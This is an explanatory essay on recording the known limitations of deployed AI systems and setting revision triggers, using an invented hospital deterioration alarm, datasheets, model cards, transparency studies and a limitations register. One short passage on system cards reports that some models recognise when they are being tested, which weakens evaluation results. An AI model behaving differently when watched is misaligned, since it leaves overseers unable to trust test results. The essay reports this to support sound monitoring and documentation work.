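# Documenting the Known Limitations of Deployed AI Systems and Deciding in Advance When to Revise Them

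## Why a deployed AI system needs a record of its limits and a plan for revision

Documenting the limitations of an AI system means keeping a current record of what the system does badly and where nobody has tested it. A revision trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that requires someone to retest, restrict, change or withdraw the system when it is met. A deployed system needs both because no one who deploys it knows every way it can fail. Its makers know some of the limits on the first day, but others emerge only in use, sometimes within days and sometimes after years.

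### Models, systems and what goes wrong with them

A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is the model plus everything around it that shapes what users get: instructions, filters, data sources, tools and the interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and finds the boundary between the two poorly defined. It defines the model as the trained parameters and architecture, and counts every other component as part of the system. In the Chinese AlienChat case, which the paper discusses, a court had to make the same distinction when it convicted the developers of a chatbot application for producing obscene material. The court held that the components they had built around the model had elicited the material, and it did not blame the model itself.

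One invented example is a hospital alarm for adult patients on ordinary wards. Every few minutes, its model uses a patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results to score the risk that the patient will need intensive care or die within 24 hours. When the score passes a cut-off, a message goes to the ward nurse's phone. The model produces only the score, and the rest of the system includes the cut-off, the feed from the patient record, the message and the instructions to the nurse. The company that built the alarm (the provider) tested it at one hospital and measured a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that of every 100 patients who deteriorated, the alarm flagged 80 beforehand and missed 20. A second hospital (the deployer) has now installed it.

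*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a real alarm, built from 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals, that predicts the same two outcomes over the same 24 hours. The invented sensitivity of 80% is also plausible, but sensitivity depends partly on the chosen cut-off, since an alarm that flagged every patient would catch every case. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used alarm for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. At a cut-off that caught 82% of cases, only about one in nine flagged hospital visits was a case of sepsis.

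An exclusion is a use, population or condition for which the system is declared unsuitable or untested. In the invented example, nobody tested the alarm on children, so children are an exclusion. A failure mode is a describable way the system can go wrong under identifiable conditions within its intended use. For example, the alarm scores patients too low when their blood results come back late. An incident is an event that harms a particular person on a particular date. One night a man's results are stuck in the laboratory, the alarm sends no message, and he reaches intensive care six hours late. If a passing nurse had noticed him in time, this would have been a near miss. A failure mode can exist for years without causing an incident, and it may take several incidents before anyone recognises the failure mode behind them. The known limitations are the exclusions and failure modes that the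 provider or deployer is aware of, and the register is the maintained list of them.

An exclusion that looks minor can cover many cases. The second version of the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, comes with a recommendation to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed that advice at four US health systems. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases from the evaluation, so the accuracy figures at one site do not cover three in ten cases. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that test conditions are part of a performance claim, and that anyone who extends the claim beyond them needs new evidence. Its example is driverless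 cars, which their makers test for particular roads, weather and traffic.

### Why testing before release does not settle the matter

Tests of an AI system never quite match the way it is used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this difference the "evaluation gap" and cites an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests barely changed.

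More reliable numbers are available for hospital software because outsiders have checked it repeatedly. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled outside checks of Epic's tools. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model, but the outside studies averaged 0.65. For Epic's deterioration index, the tool most like the invented alarm, the outside figure was much closer to the company's, at 0.79 against 0.80. But in one of those studies the index's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals, so a provider's average can be honest and still be wrong for a hospital that relies on it.

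Cut-offs transfer even less well between hospitals. Wong and colleagues found that the newer sepsis model detected 60% of cases at a cut-off of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, although every site had first tuned the model on its own patients. If the second hospital in the invented example copies the first hospital's cut-off, it will have little idea what sensitivity to expect.

A language model can give different answers to the same request, a difficulty that a hospital score mostly lacks. Some of this variation is deliberate, since the software usually picks each word partly at random, but some remains when operators turn the randomness off. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that gpt-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, still gave differing outputs about a quarter of the time on exact repeats. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains one cause.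 Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can alter how the hardware groups its additions. Computers round as they add, so a different grouping gives a very slightly different sum, which can change the word the software picks. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a measurement in which test scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the software serving the model changed.

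A record of a system's limits is more useful if its errors recur on particular questions, because recurring errors can be described. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped in families of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, their average fell to 85.8%. (That figure combines repetition with rewording, so it does not isolate identical requests.) If errors fell at random, a model with a 97% success rate would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, which suggests that the errors cluster on particular questions.

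Conditions change after a system is deployed. The *Request For Public Comment* (2025) from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and infrastructure among the things that alter the performance of AI-enabled devices. The FDA adds that the usual tests on past data "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that people also adapt to a system's outputs and find new uses for it. On the invented ward, nurses who have come to trust the alarm might check unflagged patients less often, leaving the model with fewer measurements than it had in the test.

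Finally, the system itself changes. Providers replace models and adjust the components around them, at times without notice. Epic's two sepsis models share a name, but the first is a weighted sum of risk factors and the second a large collection of decision trees, so a test of one is poor evidence about the other. According to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations were running the second in August 2025 and more than 100 were still on the first. Agents, systems that carry out chains of actions on their own, can change without anyone installing an update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that an agent that keeps a memory is a different test object from one week to the next.

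### Three kinds of drift

Drift is the general word for such change over time. The FDA document uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for one phenomenon. This usage is common but unhelpful, because three different things can happen and they need different repairs.

The inputs can change. If a neighbouring hospital closes its geriatric ward, the patients under the invented alarm become older and frailer. The score for any given patient is as good as before, but more of the patients are now the kind the alarm handles badly.

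The right answer for the same input can change. If the hospital opens an intermediate unit for patients who would have gone to intensive care, the same vital signs no longer lead to the outcome that the model learned to predict. A new definition of the outcome can have this effect even if nothing changes on the ward. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits and counted 5,832 cases under the first, 3,881 under the second and 2,366 under the third. The model's AUROC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively. The study did not compare the definitions over time, but if a hospital switched from the first to the third, its sepsis count would fall by more than half without any improvement in its patients' health.

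The system's behaviour can also change. If the provider retrains the model or someone alters the data feed, the same patient may get a different score even though the correct answer is the same. The obvious remedy is to roll back to the earlier version, but this doesn't help when the patients have changed, for example when those on a ward are older than before.

All three may appear on a monitoring chart as falling sensitivity. Drift does not always occur. Dutta and colleagues checked their model weekly for five and a half months, with its version held fixed, and detected none. A poor result in the alarm's first month at the second hospital would not be drift, because the alarm would have moved to a new place where the 80% figure might never have been true.

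### The cycle

Since the limits keep changing, the record and the system have to go round together. On the invented alarm, one turn goes like this:

1. Document. The register states that the provider measured 80% sensitivity at one hospital, on adult wards, and that nobody has tested the alarm elsewhere or on children.
2. Observe. The second hospital counts the patients who deteriorate and how many of them the alarm had flagged.
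3. Compare with the trigger. Staff set the result beside a minimum that the hospital wrote down before installation.
4. Revise. If the result is below the minimum, a person named in the plan lowers the cut-off, limits the alarm to certain wards or switches it off.
5. Document again. The new sensitivity, cut-off, version and date go into the register, because the old test no longer describes what is running.

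Official advice broadly agrees on this approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes risk management as a repeating cycle, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for clear criteria for releasing, updating and retracting agents. In the AI risk playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the chapter on responding to risks, *Manage*, makes thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system part of routine monitoring. The third step is the least settled. In 2025 the FDA was still asking the public what should trigger a closer evaluation. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which summarises workshops for NIST, reports that practitioners there were calling for "deviation thresholds".

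### Why the trigger has to come first

Suppose the second hospital never wrote down a minimum, and after six months it finds that the alarm flagged 72 of 100 deteriorating patients instead of the expected 80. The people who chose the alarm, paid for it and told the wards to trust it must now decide whether the shortfall is serious. They could reasonably argue for waiting because the winter was hard, the staff are still learning, and 100 patients is a small sample. Some of those reasons may be true, but they are easy to accept for people who would otherwise have to admit an error and spend more money. The provider is unlikely to argue with them, because it would like to show the hospital to other customers.

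The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports the commercial part of this argument. It says that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and that delaying a release for more testing can reduce market share. The report is about developers of general-purpose AI, but a maker of hospital alarms also has competitors. The part about pride and money already spent is based on how people generally behave, and the report says that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is limited.

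Before installation, the same people can ask how many missed patients would be too many, before they know which answer will be inconvenient. They can also decide how to count them, which matters as much as the number. A hospital that chose among the three sepsis definitions after seeing the results could report an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model. A usable trigger therefore includes the threshold, the measure, the definition behind it, the period and the action.

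A threshold set early rests on less evidence than will be available later. The second hospital has no data of its own when it writes down the minimum, and if it sets the minimum too high, it may switch off an alarm that was saving lives. The hospital can reduce this risk by grading its response, so that it only has to test again if there is weak evidence of a problem, and has to restrict or withdraw the alarm if the evidence is strong. It may also change the minimum later, provided it does so in writing and before it looks at the next batch of results.

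A harder limitation is that people can write triggers only for failures they have imagined. If few patients had late blood results, the alarm could miss nearly all of them for years while overall sensitivity stayed at 80%. A trigger therefore works best as a minimum duty. The hospital must act when the trigger is met, but a doctor who sees something odd on the ward is free to act sooner.

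## What datasheets and model cards record, and how well they are filled in

Documenting limitations is the first step of the cycle, and developers already have standard forms for it. A datasheet describes why and how a dataset was made, what it contains, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Both forms include good questions about limitations, but researchers who reviewed tens of thousands of them found that most people who filled them in had left those questions unanswered.

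### Datasheets

Makers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) proposed doing the same for the data that models learn from. The comparison fits because a small, seemingly harmless variation in a component can have serious consequences for the circuit around it.

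The form has about fifty questions in seven groups. Gebru and colleagues want the creators of a dataset to read all of them before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They also want people, not software, to write the answers, because the form is meant to make the creators think. The table shows the groups, with sample answers for the data behind the invented hospital alarm.

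| Group | What the creators write down | Sample answer for the invented alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, for whom and with whose money | To predict intensive care or death within 24 hours |
| Composition | What each record holds, how many there are, who or what is missing, known errors | Adults on ordinary wards; some blood results missing |
| Collection | Where the data came from, when, and whether people consented | Patient records from one hospital |
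| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they changed or removed, and whether they kept the raw data | Each blood result filed under the time of the blood draw |
| Uses | Tasks that the data suit, and tasks that they do not | Not for models that score children |
| Distribution | Who may have the data and on what terms | Company staff only |
| Maintenance | Who looks after the data, how they correct and update it, what happens to old versions | The company's data team; yearly update |

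The entry about blood results explains why the invented alarm scores patients too low when their results come back late. The training data record each result at the time the blood was drawn, as if the laboratory had returned it instantly. On a real ward the result arrives an hour or more later, and until then the model lacks a number that it always had in training. If the provider's test records were processed the same way, the test would not reveal the problem, and the measured sensitivity of 80% would be too high. A careful reader of the datasheet could predict all this without running the model.

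Labels can cause similar problems. The alarm's label is "went to intensive care or died within 24 hours". If a patient was getting worse but the ward staff treated them in time to prevent both outcomes, the dataset counts that patient as stable. A model trained on such labels will tend to give low scores to the kind of patient the staff usually rescue, but another hospital with fewer nurses may not rescue them.

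The best-known cases involve people missing from the data. Gebru and colleagues cite a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men but wrong for as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. Several of the composition questions are meant to expose such gaps early. Creators state whether the data are a sample of a larger set and, if so, whether the sample is representative and how they checked. For data about people, creators also describe how the records divide by age, gender or other group.

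The maintenance questions cover what happens after release. The creators name whoever maintains the dataset and state whether an erratum exists. They say whether they will update the data, for instance to correct labelling errors, and if so how often, who will do it and how users will hear about it. They also say whether they will keep supporting older versions and, if not, how users will learn that a version is obsolete.

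These questions matter because correcting a dataset does not fix the models already trained on it. If the company behind the invented alarm finds that 2% of its labels are wrong, someone has to work out which models were trained on them, retrain or retest those models, and tell the hospitals. An erratum can prompt this work if the people downstream receive it. The questions include "how often", which sets a schedule, but a creator can answer all of them in full without saying how many wrong labels, or what kind, would require a correction.

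The answers also depend on who fills in the form. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) adapts the datasheet to machine translation and has an expert describe datasets that other people made. It drops the questions about supporting older versions and accepting contributions because these are not the expert's responsibility. As a result, a user of such a datasheet may learn what the data contain but not whether anyone still corrects them.

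An early draft of the form had a section on legal and ethical considerations. When Gebru and colleagues tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies, they found that teams were likely to avoid the awkward ones if they were grouped together, so they deleted the section and spread its content across the rest of the form. This finding helps to explain the figures further on.

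### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) introduced a companion document for the trained model, one or two pages long, with nine sections.

The first section of a model card, model details, records who developed the model, when, its type and its version. Mitchell and colleagues want the version included so that users can attach known bugs to the right release, although the card may still not match the model that users reach. The next section, intended use, covers the tasks and users the developers had in mind. It also lists out-of-scope uses, which are contexts where someone might plausibly try the model but should not, an idea taken from warning labels on food and toys. One sample entry is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

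Factors are whatever might make a model's performance vary, including groups of people, instruments such as the camera that took a picture, and surroundings such as poor light. Developers list the factors they believe are relevant, then the factors they report on, and explain any difference between the lists. This difference may be the most useful part of the card for a deployer, because it shows which conditions the developers expect to matter but report no results for.

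The metrics section gives the performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, the cut-off and the uncertainty. Mitchell and colleagues would like digital cards to have a slider that shows how each figure changes with the cut-off. Two further sections describe the test and training data, though Mitchell and colleagues accept that companies may keep training data confidential and give only basic facts about it.

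The quantitative analyses give results for each factor and for combinations of factors. To show why combinations matter, the paper describes a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for factory work, but Black women had no chance of either job. The judges concluded that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it had hired many women and many Black people. A test that reports on women and on Black people separately can miss a failure in the same way.

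The card ends with ethical considerations and with caveats, where developers name relevant groups that the test data left out and recommend further tests.

### What an average would have hidden

Mitchell and colleagues filled in a model card for a program that detects smiles in photographs. They intended the program for tasks such as putting cartoon smiles on pictures or describing photographs to blind people. They ruled out using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs had judged only what a face looked like. The test data came from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs.

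The card gives four overall error rates, all between 4% and 14% at the chosen cut-off. One is the false negative rate, the share of smiling people whom the program misses. Another is the false discovery rate, the share of photographs labelled "smiling" in which the person is not smiling. When the researchers split the results by age and gender, older men had a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, and men as a whole had a higher false negative rate than women.

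An average can hide a high error rate in a small group, as some invented numbers within the card's range show. Suppose the program labels 1,000 photographs "smiling" and 100 of them show older men. If 14 of those 100 labels and 45 of the other 900 are wrong, the overall false discovery rate is 59 in 1,000, or 5.9%. Anyone who saw only that figure would expect about 6 errors among the older men instead of 14. The smaller the group, the less its error rate affects the average and the harder it is to detect from the average alone.

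A high false discovery rate does not prove that the program reads older men's faces badly, because the rate also depends on how many people in the group are smiling. Suppose the program misses 10% of smiles and wrongly finds a smile on 7% of unsmiling faces in each of two groups of 2,000 photographs. In the first group 1,000 people are smiling, so it finds 900 real smiles and 70 false ones, a false discovery rate of 7%. In the second only 700 are smiling, so it finds 630 real smiles and 91 false ones, a rate of 13%. This is a reason to print several error rates side by side, as the card does. Similarly, a ward with few deteriorating patients will see a larger share of false alarms from the hospital alarm, even with the same model and cut-off.

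The smile card also shows how missing data limits what anyone can know about a model. CelebA has no labels for skin type, and its gender and age labels are guesses by outsiders who looked at the pictures. So Mitchell and colleagues could list skin type, camera and lighting as relevant factors, but they could report only on gender and age. They acknowledge this in their caveats and mention that other researchers had found disproportionate errors related to race and skin type, but nobody had measured the size of this limitation.

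The paper's other example is a program from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that scores how toxic an online comment is likely to seem. The card compares versions 1 and 5. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", a problem some users had already noticed. Version 5 performed much more evenly. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should update the card with every release.

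A model card can break down performance by type of image as well as by group of people. Google's *Face Detection* card gives recall (sensitivity) for six kinds of shot, ranging from 0.91 to 0.94, with better results on crowds and groups than on close-ups. The differences are small, but a buyer who wants to detect faces held close to a phone can see that recall is likely to be near the low end of that range.

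### How much of the form people fill in

Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models and datasets, recommends a structure for uploaders' cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site as of October 2022. They found cards for 32,111 (43%), and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to identify the sections in each one.

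| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

If models without cards are included, only about 7% of models on Hugging Face had a limitations section. Even among the 100 most popular models, fewer than 40 had one. The share with a limitations section was also falling over time, while the share with a training section rose. Difficulty may explain part of this, since Hugging Face's user research identified the limitations and uses sections as the hardest to write. Developers already know how they trained a model, but to describe its limitations they have to investigate them and then publish what they find.

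A completed section may also give the user little information. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may protect its author, but it doesn't describe how the model fails. About half of the limitations sections for these models discussed flaws in the data, and about half discussed flaws in the model (some did both). Across all cards, the shares were 30.1% and 27.2%. Only 8.1% of authors who wrote a section on uses mentioned any misuse or unsuitable use.

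Dataset cards, Hugging Face's short form of a datasheet, follow a similar pattern. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 7,433 of 24,065 datasets had non-empty cards in March 2023. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% of the cards had text in all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. But even in the top 100 cards, the section on considerations for using the data, which covers biases and known limitations, made up only 2.1% of the words, while the general description made up 36.2%. When five people rated 150 cards for the study on a scale of up to five, general description scored 2.92 and guidance on use scored 1.14.

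These counts are now several years old, and a keyword search cannot measure quality. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) adds that earlier studies of card content never compared it with the documentation that ethics guidelines recommend. A newer sample suggests that developers now fill in more of the card, but not in much more depth. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. Limitations came up frequently but were rarely described in depth. Although the two studies agree on limitations, the jump from 15.4% to over 90% for evaluation is too large to be read as progress alone, because the newer study chose and judged its cards differently.

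### Whether a card changes anything

Liang and colleagues tested how adding model cards affects downloads. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words, and one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a full card for each. The cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team added them in two batches a week apart in November 2022. For each batch, they measured the change in average weekly downloads between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, then compared it with the change for 92 similar models that got no new card. This comparison removes any rise or fall in downloads common to both groups.

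In the batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise for the comparison models.

The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the larger batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. With samples this small, it is as likely that a few models in the other batch happened to become popular. The experiment does not show whether cards attract users.

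The experiment also measured downloads, which do not show whether anyone avoided choosing an unsuitable model. A good limitations section should deter people who were about to use the model for something it does badly, so a fall in downloads might be a good sign. A more useful experiment would give some deployers a card with specific limitations and others a card without them, then count how many in each group chose an unsuitable model.

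Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies for evidence that documentation has benefits inside organisations. They sorted the possible benefits into informing users about risks and suitable uses, helping teams work together, making developers think about ethics, and supporting good practice such as proper testing. In the empirical studies, they mostly found reasons why these benefits do not occur. Nobody rewards the people who write the documents or gives them time to do it. Information fails to pass between departments, and employees who notice an ethical problem may lack the power to act on it. Documentation also fits badly into the tools and routines that developers already use.

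Winecoff and Bogen chose studies for relevance rather than by a fixed rule, and they acknowledge that other researchers might have read the same material differently. Their review therefore can't establish how common each obstacle is. But independent evidence supports the point about routines. After trials at Microsoft, Google and IBM, Gebru and colleagues concluded that people would probably create datasheets only if doing so was part of their existing work. The Hugging Face data also fit this point. Of the few cards with a section on environmental impact, 84.8% had text that model-building software inserted automatically. Software can measure a carbon figure and fill it in, but someone has to run a test before most limitations can be documented.

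### The largest developers

Most of the models on Hugging Face come from small teams or individuals. For big companies, the most systematic check is the yearly Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

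Scores fell partly because the team rewrote many of the indicators between the two editions and added companies it had not scored before. But part of the fall reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The six returning companies for which Wan and colleagues list a decline lost between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the finding that scores fell and adds that developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI.

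Companies in the index disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effect. They published plenty of test results, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it had memorized the answers.

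Two of the indicators bear directly on revision. A company earns one point for disclosing how it numbers and retires versions, and another for a public log of changes. Earlier editions scored limitations separately, but the 2025 edition merges them with risks and trustworthiness. The merger makes sense for models whose makers worry about misuse, but a company could now probably score well under "risks" by listing dangers such as help with weapons, without describing the ordinary tasks its model gets wrong, which a hospital or a bank needs to know about.

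Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, submitted their own reports, while the index team had to compile reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A low score can therefore mean that a company withheld information or that it never gathered the information in one place, and the effect is much the same for a deployer who needs it.

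### System cards in 2026

The developers of the best-known models now publish system cards, long reports that describe a general-purpose model as released, including its tests, risks and safeguards. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 recent model and system cards, along with release pages and evaluation reports, totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, which takes about two hours to read and is 160 times the length of the average Hugging Face card in 2022. Anthropic's were the longest on average, and OpenAI's longest was for GPT-6 Astra. xAI published no extensive card for any Grok model before Grok 4.6.

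The content of the cards also varies by company. Some cards consist largely of scores on tests of ability, while others give more room to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. The number of measurements can range from a handful to dozens. Many of the tests are a company's own. Even when two companies use the same test, they may have run different parts of it or given their models different amounts of time to think, which makes the scores hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues don't blame the companies for inventing tests, since the old ones often no longer measure what matters. But a deployer who wants to know which of two models has the milder limitations will find little evidence that covers both.

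The limitations in a system card are often limitations of the evidence. Anthropic, for example, reports that its models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and that this lowers confidence in the results as a guide to real use. The original model card had no obvious place for this valuable admission. A reader who learns that a model misreads scanned tables can quickly exclude that use or write a test for it. Test awareness instead has to be addressed by monitoring the model in real use, because it means that any failure rate in the document may be too low.

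When a company releases a modest update, it may publish an addendum instead of a new card. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and OpenAI did so a month later for GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming. An addendum is quick to write and shows clearly what the company tested again, but readers have to work out which statements in the earlier card still hold. If the addendum omits a limitation, the company may have found it unchanged or may not have checked. The company could remove this doubt with little extra work by listing each earlier limitation and marking it "retested" or "carried over".

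### Snapshots written by the seller

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card is only as accurate as its author is honest, and they thought it unlikely that any standard would soon prevent misleading cards. They recommended using other checks alongside model cards, such as outside audits. Authors face pressure to be less candid because developers want people to choose their models, and Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that an informative datasheet can expose its owner to legal risk. Liang and colleagues point out that model cards, unlike peer-reviewed scientific papers, can go online without anyone's approval.

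Model card authors probably fill in only the sections they are comfortable with more often than they lie. The Hugging Face figures fit this explanation better because the limitations are mostly missing, and a missing section misleads only readers who assume it means there are no problems. Deployers can partly protect themselves by treating every blank as "not tested".

The other criticism is that a card describes a system at only one moment. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that this is especially harmful for systems that learn from feedback, because they produce and change the data they later depend on. The invented alarm would have this problem if its provider retrained it on data from the wards where it runs. Suppose a nurse responds to the alarm and treats the patient, who recovers on the ward. The new data would show a high-risk patient who never went to intensive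 care, which looks like a false alarm. Because the treatment worked, the retrained model would give the next such patient a lower score. A datasheet written before installation could not show this, since the misleading records did not yet exist.

A Reward Report is meant to keep up with such changes. Its six sections prompt designers to write down what they want from the system and how they expect it to behave, and then to reassess it repeatedly in use. It ends with a log of every change. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) makes a broader case for documents of this kind and recommends that designers draw on users' comments and data from the public. The written expectations are the useful new part, because a result that falls short of them contradicts what the designers themselves wrote. The designers still need a rule for what to do about a shortfall, which the log does not supply.

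The weakness of living documents is that someone has to keep updating them. The obstacles that Winecoff and Bogen list are greater for a report that needs attention every month than for a form that an author completes once. A colleague of Liang et al. needed 40 minutes to write a decent card, and most uploaders had not spent even that long. Short static cards do exist, in the tens of thousands, for the models that people download most. It is less certain that people read them, since downloads show only that a card was on the page. But people are more likely to read one or two pages than 30,700 words, and the length of system cards prompted Campsie and colleagues to try fitting the most useful parts of one onto something the size of a Pokémon card.

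Teams only partly have to choose between short documents and living ones, because a model card can be updated. On Hugging Face it is a text file that its owner can edit at any time, which Liang and colleagues count as one of its advantages over a scientific paper. Cards go out of date because their owners have no duty to update them. Stable facts, such as the model's purpose and test design, can stay in a short card that takes 40 minutes to write. The limitations change more often and need an owner, so they belong in a separate list that the card refers to.

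## What a register of exclusions and failure modes contains

A model card describes a system as it was at release. The register is the list people work from afterwards. Each entry covers one known limitation, with an owner who must address it and a status showing the owner's progress. When staff learn something new, they edit only the relevant entry.

### Two entries for the invented alarm

The table contains two full entries for the invented hospital alarm, an exclusion and a failure mode. Every detail in them is invented.

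| Field | Exclusion | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | ALARM-001 | ALARM-007 |
| Affected versions | All | 2.0; nobody has retested 2.1 |
| Conditions | Patient is under 18 | Patient has had dialysis in the past seven days |
| What goes wrong | Unknown; children's normal heart and breathing rates differ from adults', so scores may be too high or too low | The score stays below the cut-off while the patient deteriorates |
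| Evidence | None; untested, because the training and test records cover adults only | Test records from the first hospital: the alarm flagged 31 of 50 dialysis patients who deteriorated |
| Estimated frequency | Unknown | Sensitivity 62%, 95% interval roughly 49% to 75% |
| Severity | Possible death | Possible death |
| Who is affected | Teenagers placed on adult wards | Dialysis patients on adult wards |
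| How staff can notice | A score appears beside a birth date less than 18 years ago | No sign at the bedside; a monthly check of intensive care transfers against alarm messages |
| Workaround | The system withholds the score; nurses use the children's observation chart | Nurses take full observations every four hours, whatever the score |
| Owner | The hospital's clinical safety officer | The provider's lead developer |
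| Status | Open; block in place | Open; workaround in force, retraining under way |
| Linked trigger | Any score shown for a patient under 18 | Sensitivity in dialysis patients below the written minimum |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, or before use on any children's ward | 1 March 2027, or on release of version 2.2 |

"Unknown" appears twice in the exclusion, and it is a proper answer. A blank cell could mean that nobody knows, that nobody looked or that someone forgot to fill it in. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which consolidates 487 public disclosures about AI agents, also marks its unknowns explicitly. The model incident report in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has tick boxes for "known", "estimated" and "unknown", which would also suit a register.

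### What each field prevents

The identifier keeps people from counting one problem twice. Three nurses may describe the dialysis problem in three ways, and without a shared number the hospital could end up with three entries and three owners. *The Agent Incident Registry* includes written rules for merging several reports of one event. A stable number also lets an incident report, a card and a trigger refer to the same entry years later.

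If an entry omits the affected versions, its warning may remain after the fault is fixed, or the fault may return in a later version without a warning. The version number may not be enough on its own. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing failures of clinical AI, also has investigators record the instructions, templates, settings and local configuration active at the time. The dialysis entry notes that nobody has retested version 2.1, which is useful to a hospital about to install it.

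The register should have separate fields for the conditions and the description of what goes wrong, because people tend to write one and forget the other. A tester couldn't use an entry like "Problems with kidney patients", which leaves out the behaviour, or "Sometimes scores too low", which leaves out the conditions.

The evidence field records whether an entry rests on a measurement, a rumour or a guess. It should also show whether anyone was harmed. *The Agent Incident Registry* separates demonstrated vulnerabilities from harm in actual use, so a researcher's successful attack in a laboratory is not recorded as an injury. If the provider's test records ignored laboratory delays, the true sensitivity for dialysis patients on a ward could be lower than 62%, and a careful owner would record that too.

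Frequency and severity need separate fields, or a rare fatal failure will be overlooked among common nuisances. The field for who is affected often repeats the conditions field, but not always. If an alarm rings too often for one patient, the other patients on the ward lose the nurse's attention. Counting the people affected helps because an exclusion can sound narrower than it is, as Epic's advice on first-hour sepsis scores did.

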